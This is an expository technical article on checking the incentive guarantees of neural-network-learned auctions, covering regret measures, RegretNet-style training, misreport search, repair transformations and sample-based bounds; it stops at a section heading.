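# Verifying the incentive guarantees of learned mechanisms

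## Incentive guarantees, and what changes when a mechanism is learned

Mechanism design, which Roughgarden (2016) calls "the science of rule-making" in *Mechanism Design Basics*, is the study of how to write rules for people who hold private information and may not report it honestly. A mechanism is a set of such rules that takes a report from every participant and returns an outcome and a payment for each of them. Auctions are the standard example, but voting rules and school-choice systems are also mechanisms, mostly without payments. A participant's type is the information she has and the designer lacks. In an auction, her type consists of the values she puts on the items for sale. She can misreport her type, and an incentive guarantee is a statement that she gains nothing by doing so.

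For a long time such guarantees usually came with a proof, because economists chose rules for which they could prove them. Since 2017 researchers have also trained neural networks to serve as auctions, and many of these have no proof. Instead, researchers have searched a sample of cases for profitable lies and found only ones that gain little. How strong this evidence is depends on what exactly the guarantee is, most of which can be explained with a single-item auction.

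### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid for the same item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's utility is her value for what she receives minus what she pays, so a loser, who receives and pays nothing, has a utility of zero.

Suppose a bidder has value v and the highest of the other bids is B. If she bids above B, she wins, pays B and gains v − B. If she bids below B, she loses and gains zero. Her bid determines whether she wins but doesn't affect the price, so the most she can gain is the larger of v − B and zero. Bidding v always achieves this, because she wins when v is above B and loses when v is below B, where winning would leave her worse off.

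The argument assumes nothing about B. The rivals may be honest, confused or malicious, and truth is still her best bid. A mechanism with this property is strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC): truthful reporting is best for every participant, whatever her type and whatever the others report. Write uᵢ(vᵢ; bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) for the utility of bidder i when her type is vᵢ, she reports bᵢ and the others report b₋ᵢ. Then the condition is

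uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(vᵢ; bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) for all vᵢ, bᵢ and b₋ᵢ.

The second-price auction is also individually rational (IR), meaning that a truthful participant never does worse than by staying out. A truthful winner pays B, which is at most v, and a loser pays nothing.

Theorists often accept a weaker property. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) when truthful reporting is best on average over the others' types, provided that the others report truthfully. Suppose two bidders have independent values uniform on [0,1], and the higher bidder wins and pays half of her own bid. Against a truthful rival, a bid of b wins with probability b, so a bidder with value v has expected utility b(v − b/2), which is largest at b = v. Truthful bidding is therefore optimal on average, but not in every case. A bidder with value 0.9 who knew that her rival had bid 0.1 would bid 0.11 and pay 0.055, rather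 than bid truthfully and pay 0.45. The result also depends on the uniform distribution and generally fails for other distributions.

Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, note that bidders in a strategyproof auction do not need to know how their rivals' values are distributed. However, when several items are on sale, the best strategyproof auction can earn the seller strictly less than the best BIC one.

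### One item is solved, two mostly are not

For a single item, theory pins down the truthful auctions almost completely. The result goes back to Roger Myerson's work of 1981, and Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of incentive compatible single-parameter mechanisms revisited*, give a careful statement of it. Fix the other bids and let f(x) be the amount a bidder receives when she bids x. If the mechanism is strategyproof, f never falls as x rises. Conversely, for any such monotone f there are payments that make truth dominant, and they are unique up to a constant C:

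p(x) = C + x·f(x) − ∫₀ˣ f(z) dz.

The first claim follows from two inequalities. A bidder with value x must not gain by reporting y, and a bidder with value y must not gain by reporting x. Adding them cancels the payments and leaves (x − y)(f(x) − f(y)) ≥ 0, so f is nondecreasing. In a single-item auction, f jumps from 0 to 1 at the rival bid B, so with C = 0 the formula gives a winner's price of x − (x − B) = B. If the highest bidder wins and losers pay nothing, the second-price rule is therefore the only truthful payment rule.

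Apt and Heering found that several standard proofs of uniqueness relied on integration by parts, which can fail when f has a jump, as it does in a single-item auction. They supplied an elementary proof for the usual cases and a more advanced one for the rest. The theorem still holds, but the gap in the earlier proofs shows that published derivations need checking too.

Myerson also found which single-item auction earns the most. For two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], it is a second-price auction with a minimum price of one half. With more items, a type becomes a list of numbers, and what the seller charges for one item affects how much she can earn from another. Liu and colleagues note that even with one buyer, the best mechanism may need bundles or lotteries, sometimes infinitely many lotteries, and that the maximum revenue can fall when buyers' values rise.

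The case of two bidders and two items is the usual example of how little is known about optimal auctions. In January 2026, You, Zhuang and colleagues wrote in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* that the exact optimum was unknown even there. In November 2026, Okada and Mikami solved part of this problem in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*. Their solution covers values uniform on [c, c+1] when c is at least 91/15 (about 6.07), and they verified the main theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The optimal auction splits the items only if each bidder outbids the other on a different item by more than 1/3. Otherwise the bidder with the higher total bid gets both, as long as that total clears a minimum price for the pair.

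For values uniform on [0,1], the usual benchmark, the optimum is still unknown. The best known strategyproof auction earns about 0.876. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) proved in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* that no strategyproof auction can earn more than 0.892.

Liu and colleagues found the exact optimal auction when each value can take only two levels, for any number of bidders and items, provided the values are independent draws from one distribution. They also showed that a general recipe is unlikely, because computing the optimum is #P-hard once the number of possible values is part of the problem. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult combinatorial puzzle. This holds even with two items, and even with a single buyer.

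An older computational approach is to write the whole problem as a linear program, with variables for the outcome at every combination of reports and a constraint for every possible lie. The program quickly becomes very large. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports about 100,000 variables and four million constraints for two bidders, three items and five possible values per item. The solver ran for 69 hours, while a neural network found a nearly truthful auction for the same setting in just over nine hours.

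### What it means to learn a mechanism

A neural network is a function that alternates weighted sums with a simple non-linear step. Its many adjustable numbers are called weights. The most common non-linear step, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A training sample is a set of valuation profiles, each a list of all the participants' types, drawn from the distribution the designer assumes. Gradient ascent raises a quantity by repeatedly computing its slope with respect to some numbers and changing them slightly in the direction that increases it.

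In *Automated Mechanism Design*, Curry, Fan and colleagues describe the common approach. The network takes in bids and outputs an allocation and payments, and training adjusts its weights to raise average revenue on the sample. The designer builds some constraints into the network's structure, so that it cannot sell an item twice or charge a bidder more than the value she reported. Strategyproofness is much harder to build in when there are several bidders and several items. In RegretNet, the best-known design, the training procedure searches for profitable lies and penalises the network for them. The penalty pushes the gains from lying towards zero but does not guarantee that they reach it.

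A small invented auction shows what "close to zero" can mean. Two bidders have independent values uniform on [0,1]. The higher bidder wins and pays 0.98 times the lower bid plus 0.02 times her own bid. This auction can represent a network that has nearly learned the second-price rule. It has the same allocation as the second-price auction but charges a different price, so by Myerson's result it cannot be truthful. There are at least three answers to the question of how far it is from being truthful.

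### Three scores for one rule

The ex post regret of a bidder is the most she could gain by misreporting at one valuation profile v, with the others' reports fixed:

regretᵢ(v) = max over b of [ uᵢ(vᵢ; b, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ].

In the toy auction, suppose that v₁ is above v₂ and both bidders are truthful. Bidder 1 wins and pays 0.98v₂ + 0.02v₁, which leaves her with 0.98(v₁ − v₂). Her best lie is to bid just above v₂, which still wins but lowers the price to almost v₂ and leaves her with almost v₁ − v₂. Her regret is the difference, 0.02(v₁ − v₂). When v₁ is below v₂, she loses, and winning would cost more than the item is worth to her, so her regret is zero. Her regret is largest when v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, where it reaches 0.02.

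Expected ex post regret is the average of that quantity over the distribution of profiles:

E over v of { max over b of [ uᵢ(vᵢ; b, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ] }.

For two uniform values, v₁ − v₂ averages 1/6 when negative differences count as zero, so expected regret is 0.02/6, or about 0.0033, per bidder. Dütting and colleagues train their networks to reduce expected regret, which they estimate by averaging over a sample.

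The third score belongs to a bidder who knows her own value but not her rival's bid. Her ex interim gain is the most that a participant of her type gains from a single misreport, on average over the others' types:

max over b of E over v₋ᵢ of [ uᵢ(vᵢ; b, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ].

In the toy auction, a bidder with value v₁ who bids b wins whenever the rival's value t is below b, and pays 0.98t + 0.02b. Integrating v₁ minus that price over t from 0 to b gives an expected utility of v₁b − 0.51b². Bidding truthfully therefore yields 0.49v₁². The best bid is v₁/1.02, about 2 per cent below the true value, and yields v₁²/2.04, or roughly 0.4902v₁². The gain from misreporting is about 0.0002v₁², which even at the highest value, v₁ = 1, is about a hundredth of the worst ex post regret.

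The last two formulas differ only in the order of "max" and "E". When the maximum is inside the average, the bidder chooses a lie for each profile, knowing what her rival has bid. When it is outside, she has to choose one lie to use against every bid her rival might make. To gain the full 0.02(v₁ − v₂), she has to bid just above v₂, which she cannot see. If she lowers her bid without knowing v₂, she saves a little each time she wins but sometimes loses an item she wanted.

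Expected ex post regret is the average of a maximum, and the ex interim gain is the maximum of an average, so the regret can never be smaller than the gain. In this auction, a bidder of type v₁ has an expected ex post regret of 0.01v₁², which is 51 times the ex interim gain. The ratio grows as the auction improves. If the weight on the winner's own bid falls from 0.02 to 0.01, ex post regret halves while the ex interim gain drops to about a quarter of its previous value.

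Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) draw the same contrast in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* between their ex interim measure and the ex post measure of Dütting and colleagues, and call the two complementary. Which matters more depends on what bidders can find out about their rivals' bids. The ex interim gain suits a one-off sealed auction among strangers. A bidder who meets the same rivals many times a day can often guess their bids, so her incentive to misreport is closer to the ex post figure.

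| Two bidders, values uniform on [0,1] | Worst ex post regret | Expected ex post regret, per bidder | Largest ex interim gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the lower bid (second-price) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner pays 0.98 × lower bid + 0.02 × own bid | 0.02 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 |
| Winner pays half her own bid | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The last row is the BIC auction from earlier. Its ex interim gain is exactly zero, but its expected regret is almost forty times the toy auction's. A reported incentive violation of "0.001" therefore means little unless the reader knows which column's measure it uses.

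None of the three scores describes how bidders will actually bid, and the seller's revenue depends on those bids. In the toy auction, the best blind lie earns a bidder with value 1 an extra 0.0002, but it moves her bid by almost 0.02, about a hundred times as much. Curry and colleagues warn more generally that a small violation, measured in utility, may cause a larger shift in bidding.

### Derived and measured guarantees

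The proof for the second-price auction has two cases, the bidder's value v above the highest competing bid B and v below B (at a tie every bid earns zero). It covers every pair of numbers and assumes no distribution. A measured guarantee, however, depends on a distribution. Dütting and colleagues observe that if expected ex post regret is exactly zero and the distribution covers all possible profiles, the auction is strategyproof "except for measure zero events". In practice training stops when expected regret is small but positive, which still allows large regret on rare profiles.

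A bound on expected regret limits how often large regrets occur but hardly limits how large they are. Dütting and colleagues show that an expected regret of 0.001 leaves at most a 10 per cent chance of a regret above 0.01. For the toy auction, the same inequality caps that chance at one third, and the actual chance is one eighth.

Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction, except that the winner pays her own bid in full if the lower bid is under 0.001. Expected regret per bidder is about 0.0005, less than a sixth of the toy auction's. But when one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 0, the first bidder's regret is 1, the entire value of the item. The exception applies to about one profile in 500, so a test on 500 random profiles would miss it more than a third of the time. Curry and colleagues warn that trained auctions could likewise have very large violations in a tiny share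 of types, which the usual measurements could miss. Balcan and colleagues leave worst-case notions out of their study because, they argue, nobody can hope to measure them from samples of types.

There is a second gap, at the profiles that the test does include. The formula for regret calls for the best of all possible lies, and a tester has only the best lie that her search turned up. Estimated regret is the gain from that lie, true regret is the gain from the best lie that exists, and the first never exceeds the second. The usual misreport search is gradient ascent on the bid. You and colleagues write its step as

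b ← b + γ · (slope of the bidder's utility at b),

where γ sets the step size. The tester repeats this from a number of random starting bids and keeps the best result.

Suppose the true values in the toy auction are 0.9 and 0.5. A search that starts from a bid of 0.8, where the slope is −0.02, moves down towards 0.5 and, with small enough steps, finds nearly all of the true regret of 0.008. A search that starts from 0.1 never moves, because a losing bidder's utility is zero and stays zero when she bids slightly more. A tester who used only that starting point would record no regret. Utilities in trained networks change less abruptly than this, but You and colleagues find their utility surfaces uneven enough to trap a search in the same way.

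Revenue can reveal what such a search misses. Jiang and colleagues computed an upper bound of 0.892 on the revenue of any strategyproof auction of two items to two bidders with values uniform on [0,1]. RegretNet's reported revenue in that setting is about 0.908, which overstates what a seller could earn from an auction that gives bidders no reason to lie.

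## How regret-based training works, and what its results show

Most later learned auctions copy or modify RegretNet, which consists of an allocation network and a payment network. Both networks take every bidder's bid for every item as input. Dütting and colleagues built individual rationality and the rule against selling an item twice into the last layers, and relied on training for strategyproofness.

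### From bids to allocations and payments

For each item j, the allocation network computes a raw score sᵢⱼ for every bidder i, and one more for a dummy bidder who stands for the item staying unsold. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

zᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖⱼ),

where the sum runs over the bidders and the dummy. The results are positive and add up to one, so the real bidders' chances of getting the item never total more than one. With two bidders and three equal scores, each bidder gets the item with probability 1/3, and the seller keeps it with probability 1/3.

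The payment network outputs a fraction fᵢ between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The auction charges her that fraction of the value she reported for her expected allocation:

pᵢ = fᵢ · Σⱼ zᵢⱼbᵢⱼ.

This makes the auction individually rational on average over its random draws. The guarantee covers only truthful bidders, since a bidder who overstates her values may pay more than the items are worth to her.

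### The search for lies inside training

Training uses a sample of 640,000 valuation profiles in batches of 128. For every profile and bidder in a batch, the program holds the weights fixed and improves a candidate misreport with 25 steps of gradient ascent. The bidder's gain from the resulting misreport is her estimated regret. The program then holds the misreports fixed and updates the weights once to raise revenue and make those misreports less profitable. It stores the misreports and resumes the search from them when the same batch comes round again, up to 80 times in all. If the search misses a profitable misreport, that misreport adds nothing to the loss, so training does not discourage it.

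The loss is an augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to enforce a constraint by putting a price on violations:

C = −(average revenue) + Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Rᵢ².

Here Rᵢ is bidder i's average estimated regret, λᵢ is the price of that regret, and ρ sets the weight of the squared term. After every 100 batches the program updates the prices:

λᵢ ← λᵢ + ρRᵢ.

Regret is never negative, so the price keeps rising until the regret is gone.

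The toy auction from the previous section shows why the loss needs both penalties. Let δ be the weight on the winner's own bid, which was 0.02 there. With truthful bidders the average revenue is 1/3 + δ/3, and each bidder's expected regret is δ/6. If both prices equal λ, the loss is

C = −1/3 − δ/3 + λδ/3 + ρδ²/36.

Training starts with λ = 0 and ρ = 100. The loss is then smallest at δ = 0.06, because the squared penalty is almost flat near zero and a little regret adds less to the loss than the extra revenue subtracts. Each bidder's regret is 0.01, so the update raises λ to 0 + 100 × 0.01 = 1. With λ = 1, the two linear terms in δ cancel and the loss is smallest at δ = 0, which gives the second-price auction.

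A real network has thousands of weights and no such simple solution. Dütting and colleagues note that their solver may not reach the best possible auction.

The main test of RegretNet used a case whose optimal auction is known, with one bidder, two items, and values uniform on [0,1]. That auction sells either item for 2/3 and both for (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862, and earns about 0.549. After about 11 hours of training, RegretNet earned 0.554 with a regret below 0.001, and its allocation followed the optimal one with slightly blurred boundaries. The same procedure handled five bidders and ten items, a case with no known optimum, in under 13 hours. *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (2025) builds on the method for combinatorial auctions, in which a bundle may be worth more or less than the sum of its items.

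### A trained liar and a regret budget

RegretNet's results depend heavily on how fast λ and ρ rise. In *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020) swapped the schedules that Dütting and colleagues had tuned for auctions of three sizes. With the 1×2 schedule, the 5×10 auction's revenue fell from 6.749 to 4.768. With the 5×10 schedule, the 1×2 auction earned only 0.332, with a regret of 0.018.

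The loss also offers no fixed way to compare finished auctions. One auction might earn 1.01 with a regret of 0.02, and another 1.00 with a regret of 0.01. With ρ = 1, the auction that earns more has the lower loss if λ is 0.1 and the higher loss if λ is 10. Rahme and colleagues replaced this loss with

−(√P − √R) + R,

where P is total revenue and R is total regret. It has no prices to tune. The term √P − √R comes from a theorem, derived below, about what an auction would earn after a repair that removes its regret. By that measure the auction that earns 1.00 is better, with 0.90 against 0.86.

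ALGnet also drops the separate search for each profile. Instead, another neural network, the misreporter, takes a profile and outputs a lie for each bidder. Similar profiles tend to have similar best lies, so what the misreporter learns on one profile helps with others. Training updates the misreporter 100 times for every update of the auction. ALGnet roughly matched RegretNet, with a revenue of 0.555 and a regret of 0.00055 in the 1×2 setting, but the accuracy of the regret in its loss depends on how close the misreporter's lies are to the best ones.

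Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, let the designer set the permitted regret directly. Their RegretFormer uses attention layers, which relate each bid to the others and ignore the order in which bidders and items appear. Its loss has a single price γ for everyone's regret:

−ΣᵢPᵢ + γ ΣᵢRᵢ, with γ ← max(0, γ + η[log(ΣᵢRᵢ / ΣᵢPᵢ) − log B]).

Pᵢ is bidder i's average payment, B is the regret budget as a share of revenue, and η sets the speed of adjustment. γ rises when regret exceeds the budget and falls when regret is below it. Because γ can fall, unlike the Lagrange multipliers in RegretNet, training tends to use the whole budget. The budget starts loose and tightens gradually, because starting with a tight budget can trap the network at low revenue.

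With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer earned 6.121 with a regret budget of 0.1 per cent of revenue and 5.745 with a budget of 0.01 per cent. RegretNet earned 5.02 with the smaller budget. Selling each item in its own Myerson auction earns 5.31 and is exactly truthful, so a designer who wants very low regret may do better without a network.

The regret budget limits only the regret that the search during training finds. That search took 50 steps. When Ivanov and colleagues ran 1,000 steps on the trained RegretNet auction, they found regret 3.7 times the budget. In a later paper, You and colleagues found violations in RegretFormer many times larger than those reported.

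### Training against small lies only

The misreport search takes up most of the training time. Okada (2025), in *Accelerating Automated Auction Design using Sufficiency of Local Incentive Compatibility*, cut it from 25 steps to a single step that starts at the bidder's true values. A theorem that Gabriel Carroll published in 2012 justifies this. It assumes that values are additive (a bundle is worth the sum of its items) and that the set of possible types is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its members). Under these assumptions, if no type gains by imitating a nearby type, and no nearby type gains by imitating it, then no type gains from any misreport.

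The proof follows the straight line from the true type v to the lie b in short steps t₀ = v, t₁, …, t_K = b. Hold the other bids fixed, and write U(t) for the utility of a truthful bidder of type t and g(t) for her allocation. Type tₖ does not gain by imitating tₖ₊₁, so

U(tₖ) ≥ U(tₖ₊₁) − (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)·g(tₖ₊₁).

Adding these inequalities along the line gives

U(v) ≥ U(b) − Σₖ (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)·g(tₖ₊₁).

Because neighbouring types do not envy each other, (b − v)·g(t) never falls as t moves towards b, just as f never falls in Myerson's result. Replacing every g(tₖ₊₁) with g(b) therefore cannot decrease the sum, so U(v) ≥ U(b) − (b − v)·g(b). The right-hand side is what type v gets by reporting b.

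The proof requires every local gain to be exactly zero, because small gains can add up along the line. Suppose a seller gives an item to a single bidder whatever she reports and charges her a tenth of her report. A plain gradient step of size 0.1 from the truth lowers her report by 0.01, and she gains 0.001. If her value is 1 and she reports zero, she gains 0.1, a hundred times as much.

Okada therefore still needed a wide search after training, with 1,000 random starts per case, to find out how truthful the auctions were. With three bidders and ten items, training time fell by about 80 per cent, from 6.5 hours to 1.3, but regret nearly tripled, from 0.0022 to 0.0061. With two bidders and five items, regret was almost unchanged, at 0.0016 against 0.0015 for ordinary training.

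### Revenue that is too high to be honest

All these losses use the payments that truthful bidders would make. In the toy auction, a positive δ raises revenue from truthful bidders from 1/3 to (1 + δ)/3. But if each bidder responds optimally to the other's strategy, both divide their bids by 1 + δ, and the seller still receives only 1/3.

When the optimal revenue is known, it is easy to spot revenue that depends on bidders passing up profitable lies. No strategyproof and individually rational auction can earn more than the optimum on average, so a learned auction that does must make some lies profitable. In the 1×2 setting, where the optimum is 0.549, You et al. measured 0.575 for a RegretFormer. Ivanov et al. report 0.586 for EquivariantNet, an earlier network that also ignores the order of bidders and items.

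Over 10,000 test profiles, the number You and colleagues used, the average payment in the optimal auction has a standard error of about 0.004. Chance could therefore explain RegretNet's original 0.554, but not 0.575, which is more than six standard errors above the optimum.

RegretNet also earned more than the optimal revenue with one bidder whose values are uniform on [4,16] for one item and [4,7] for the other. The optimum is 9.781, but RegretNet earned 9.951 in Ivanov and colleagues' experiments and 9.896 in Okada's. Where the optimum is unknown, revenue can be compared with a proven upper bound, such as the one from Jiang and colleagues.

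However, an auction can earn less than the optimal revenue and still let bidders gain by misreporting their values. ALGnet earned 9.737 in the setting where the optimum is 9.781, with a regret of 0.00075.

### What a violation costs to remove

For a single bidder, a simple repair removes all regret and limits the lost revenue. Rahme and colleagues prove this and credit the result to Noam Nisan. A one-bidder auction amounts to a list of outcomes with prices, plus a rule that assigns one entry to each report. Regret arises when the rule assigns the bidder an entry that is not her favourite. If the seller drops the rule, cuts every price by a fraction e and lets her choose from the list, the bidder has no reason to lie.

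A bidder's choice of entry might reduce the seller's revenue, because she may prefer a much cheaper entry even if she regrets her assigned one only slightly. The discount makes this less likely because it takes more money off expensive entries than off cheap ones.

Suppose the original auction gave a bidder an entry worth x to her at price p, with regret r. From the discounted list she picks an entry worth x′, whose original price was p′. Since she prefers it after the discount,

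x′ − (1 − e)p′ ≥ x − (1 − e)p.

By the definition of regret, the same switch could have gained her at most r at the original prices:

x′ − p′ ≤ x − p + r.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives e·p′ ≥ e·p − r, or p′ ≥ p − r/e. She pays (1 − e)p′, so averaging over all types gives

new revenue ≥ (1 − e)(P − R/e).

The right-hand side is largest at e = √(R/P), where it equals P − 2√(PR) + R = (√P − √R)².

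With revenue P = 1 and regret R = 0.001, the best discount is about 3.2 per cent, and the guaranteed revenue is about 0.938. Removing a regret of 0.1 per cent of revenue can thus cost up to about 6.2 per cent of revenue. Because the possible loss grows roughly with the square root of regret, cutting regret to a hundredth of its size cuts the possible loss only to about a tenth.

In the 1×2 setting, RegretNet earns revenue of 0.554 with a regret of 0.001, which guarantees only 0.508 after repair. Selling both items together at the best fixed price earns 0.544 with no regret. The repaired network may well earn more than its guarantee, but the reported figures do not prove that it earns more than the fixed-price bundle.

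The formula also gives a lower bound on an auction's true regret, without a search for misreports. The repaired auction has no regret, so it cannot earn more than the optimum, P*. If the original auction earns P, and P exceeds P*, its true regret must therefore be at least (√P − √P*)².

| One bidder, two items, values uniform on [0,1] (optimum 0.549) | Revenue | Reported regret | Least regret that the revenue implies |
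|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet, Dütting and colleagues | 0.554 | below 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| ALGnet, Rahme and colleagues | 0.555 | 0.00055 | 0.00002 |
| RegretNet with the schedule for 3×10, Rahme and colleagues | 0.573 | 0.0012 | 0.00025 |
| RegretFormer, You and colleagues | 0.575 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| EquivariantNet, Ivanov and colleagues | 0.586 | 0.00065 | 0.0006 |

EquivariantNet's reported regret is barely above the minimum possible at its revenue, which suggests that the search for profitable lies missed some. Ivanov and colleagues did find that bidders gained 0.0013 on EquivariantNet by using lies computed for RegretFormer.

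### Repairs for several bidders

With several bidders, each bidder's price list depends on the others' bids. If all bidders choose freely from their own lists, two may choose the same item. Rahme and colleagues say it is a major open problem whether a similar guarantee holds for strategyproof auctions with more than one bidder. Their loss for such auctions is an extrapolation that works well in practice.

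Repairs do exist for the weaker property, BIC. They start from an ε-BIC auction, in which no type can gain more than ε ex interim by misreporting. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) puts a matching stage in front of the original auction. For each bidder, this stage draws two groups of types from her distribution and adds her reported type to one of them. It then pairs types across the groups to make their total utility high, and the bidder enters the auction under the type paired with hers. In effect, the stage chooses a favorable misreport for her. The substituted types come from the same distribution as the real types, so the other bidders face the same odds as before.

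With n bidders whose values lie between 0 and 1, the seller loses at most an amount of order n√ε. This version needs only samples from the bidders' true distributions, provided bidders can always opt out. In a version for general outcomes, the loss is of order nmε, where m is the largest number of types a bidder can have, but that version needs complete knowledge of the distributions.

Estimates of the bidders' average utilities, however accurate, are not enough to guarantee exact truthfulness. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with two pairings that are worth the same small amount on average. One yields that amount every time, while the other usually loses a little and very rarely gains a lot. A sample will often miss the rare gain, so a program that relies on sample averages will always accept the steady pairing but sometimes reject the erratic one. This unequal treatment of equal utilities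 is enough to break the guarantee. Cai and colleagues' method avoids the problem with randomised procedures that use raw samples to make each choice with exactly the right probability.

Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, instead rearrange the outcomes and prices. They draw an arrow from each type to every type whose deal it likes at least as well as its own. If the arrows form a loop in which some type strictly prefers the next type's deal, each type in the loop receives the deal of the type it points to. Once no such loops remain, the procedure lowers the price of a type that still envies another, along with the prices of all types whose arrows lead to it. Bidders' total value never falls, and the seller loses at most ε times the total number of types. The procedure requires each type's exact average allocation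 and payment, calculated over the true distribution of the other bidders' types.

Conitzer and colleagues also show that a loss of this order can be unavoidable if total value must not fall. In their example, a single bidder has one of m equally likely types. Type j pays jε for outcome j, which is worth exactly jε to her, but outcome j − 1 is worth as much to her and costs ε less. Each type's regret is therefore at most ε. Removing this regret requires type 2 to pay no more than type 1, type 3 no more than type 2, and so on, so everyone pays at most ε. With 101 types and ε = 0.001, revenue falls from 0.051 to 0.001.

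Conitzer and colleagues apply their repair to RegretNet, but the repair's bound on lost revenue is too loose to be useful when bidders have many types. Rounding each item's value to one of 100 levels gives a bidder 10,000 types for two items. With two such bidders and ε = 0.001, the bound allows a revenue loss of 20 in an auction that earns less than 1.

RegretNet's expected ex post regret is an average over types, whereas these repairs require ε-BIC, which limits how much each type can gain by misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues' guarantee also holds for expected regret if all types are equally likely. They prove that when the probabilities are unequal, it can be impossible to keep both the total value and nearly all the revenue.

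An invented example shows how removing a small average regret can make revenue collapse. Almost every bidder is of type A and pays 1 for her outcome. One in a thousand is of type B, who also pays 1 but would be nearly as happy with the outcome that the seller offers to another rare type, C, for almost nothing. Average regret is only about 0.001. A seller who can't sacrifice any total value has to cut B's price to almost nothing to remove it. If type A likes B's outcome nearly as much as her own, she then wants B's deal, and revenue collapses. A seller who may sacrifice a little total value can withdraw C's outcome instead.

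Even a successful repair gives only BIC, and only for the distribution used in the repair. Conitzer and colleagues prove that some ε-BIC auctions earn substantially more than any strategyproof auction can. They leave open whether low expected ex post regret, which RegretNet's training aims for, is enough to convert an auction to a strategyproof one with little loss of revenue.

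## What samples can prove about regret

The regret figures for RegretNet and its successors are averages over a sample of valuation profiles. A seller who runs such an auction will face other profiles. Statistical learning theory gives her a reason to expect low regret on those too, but the strength of that reason depends on how she chose the auction and which measure of regret she cares about.

### When the same sample trained the auction

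Training adjusts the weights until regret is low on the training profiles, so low regret there may partly reflect luck. Someone who picks the best of a thousand coin-tossers will also find an impressive run of heads. Dütting and colleagues prove a limit on how much this luck can matter. They scale values so that no bundle is worth more than 1, which in an individually rational auction keeps regret between 0 and 1. Suppose the training sample has L profiles, and consider all the auctions that a network of a given size can represent. With probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the sample, every one of these auctions satisfies

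expected regret ≤ sample regret + 2Δ + C·√(log(1/α)/L).

Both regrets are averages over the n bidders, and C is a constant. The term with α allows for a sample that is unrepresentative as a whole. It grows slowly as the seller asks for more confidence. Lowering α from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent multiplies it by only √2.

The capacity term Δ is the price of having searched through many auctions:

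Δ = min over ε of [ ε/n + 2√(2·log N(ε/2) / L) ].

Here N(ε/2) is a covering number, the smallest number of auctions a list can contain so that every auction in the class is within ε/2 of one on the list at every profile. The distance between two auctions is the sum of the differences in their allocation probabilities and payments.

The toy auctions from earlier form a simple class if the weight δ on the winner's own bid can be anything from 0 to 1. Two auctions with weights δ and δ′ charge the winner amounts that differ by at most |δ − δ′|, so every auction in the class is within 0.01 of one of 50 evenly spaced auctions. With 640,000 profiles, 2Δ is then about 0.02.

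The main difficulty in the proof is that regret contains a maximum over misreports. Suppose two auctions give a bidder utilities within ε/2 of each other, whatever her type and report. Then the highest utility she can get by misreporting differs by at most ε/2 between the auctions, and so does her truthful utility. Her regret is the first minus the second, so it differs by at most ε. A short list of representative auctions therefore gives a short list of representative regrets. The largest error among N sample averages typically grows only with the square root of log N.

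For a neural network, the list is very long. If each of d weights can take 1,000 levels, there are 1,000^d networks, and log N is proportional to d. Dütting and colleagues show that for additive bidders, Δ is at most of order

√( R·d·log(L·W·max{K, nm}) / L ),

where R is the number of hidden layers, K the number of nodes in each, m the number of items, and W a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

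RegretNet for one bidder and two items has two hidden layers of 100 nodes in each of its two networks, or about 21,000 weights. Even with W = 1 and the unstated constant set to 1, the expression comes to about 1.1 for 640,000 profiles. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this sample size. Reducing 2Δ to 0.001 would take roughly six trillion profiles. The theorem proves that sample regret and expected regret eventually converge, but it can't explain a regret of 0.001 in practice. Real networks seem to overfit far less than the theorem allows, since Dütting and colleagues got good behaviour from only about 5,000 training profiles in the smaller settings.

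*Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (2023) has a bound of the same form for mechanisms that sell information. The bound covers both ex post regret and its Bayesian counterpart, and its constants are explicit. At 99 per cent confidence and 640,000 profiles, the confidence term alone is at least 0.018.

### When the test sample is new

A seller can avoid the capacity term by testing the finished auction on new profiles, because those profiles had no part in choosing it. Dütting and colleagues used 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of quantities between 0 and 1, then gives

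expected regret ≤ test average + √(log(1/α)/(2L)).

At 99 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.015. A test average of 0.001 therefore proves that expected regret is below about 0.016.

The usual standard error is much smaller than Hoeffding's margin. *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions* (Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano, 2024) tested a RegretNet for two bidders and two items on 10,000 profiles. Regret averaged 0.007 with a standard deviation of 0.006, so the standard error is only 0.00006. But this is calculated only from the regrets in the sample, which could have missed very large regrets at very rare profiles. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it allows for such regrets.

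### A finite list of lies

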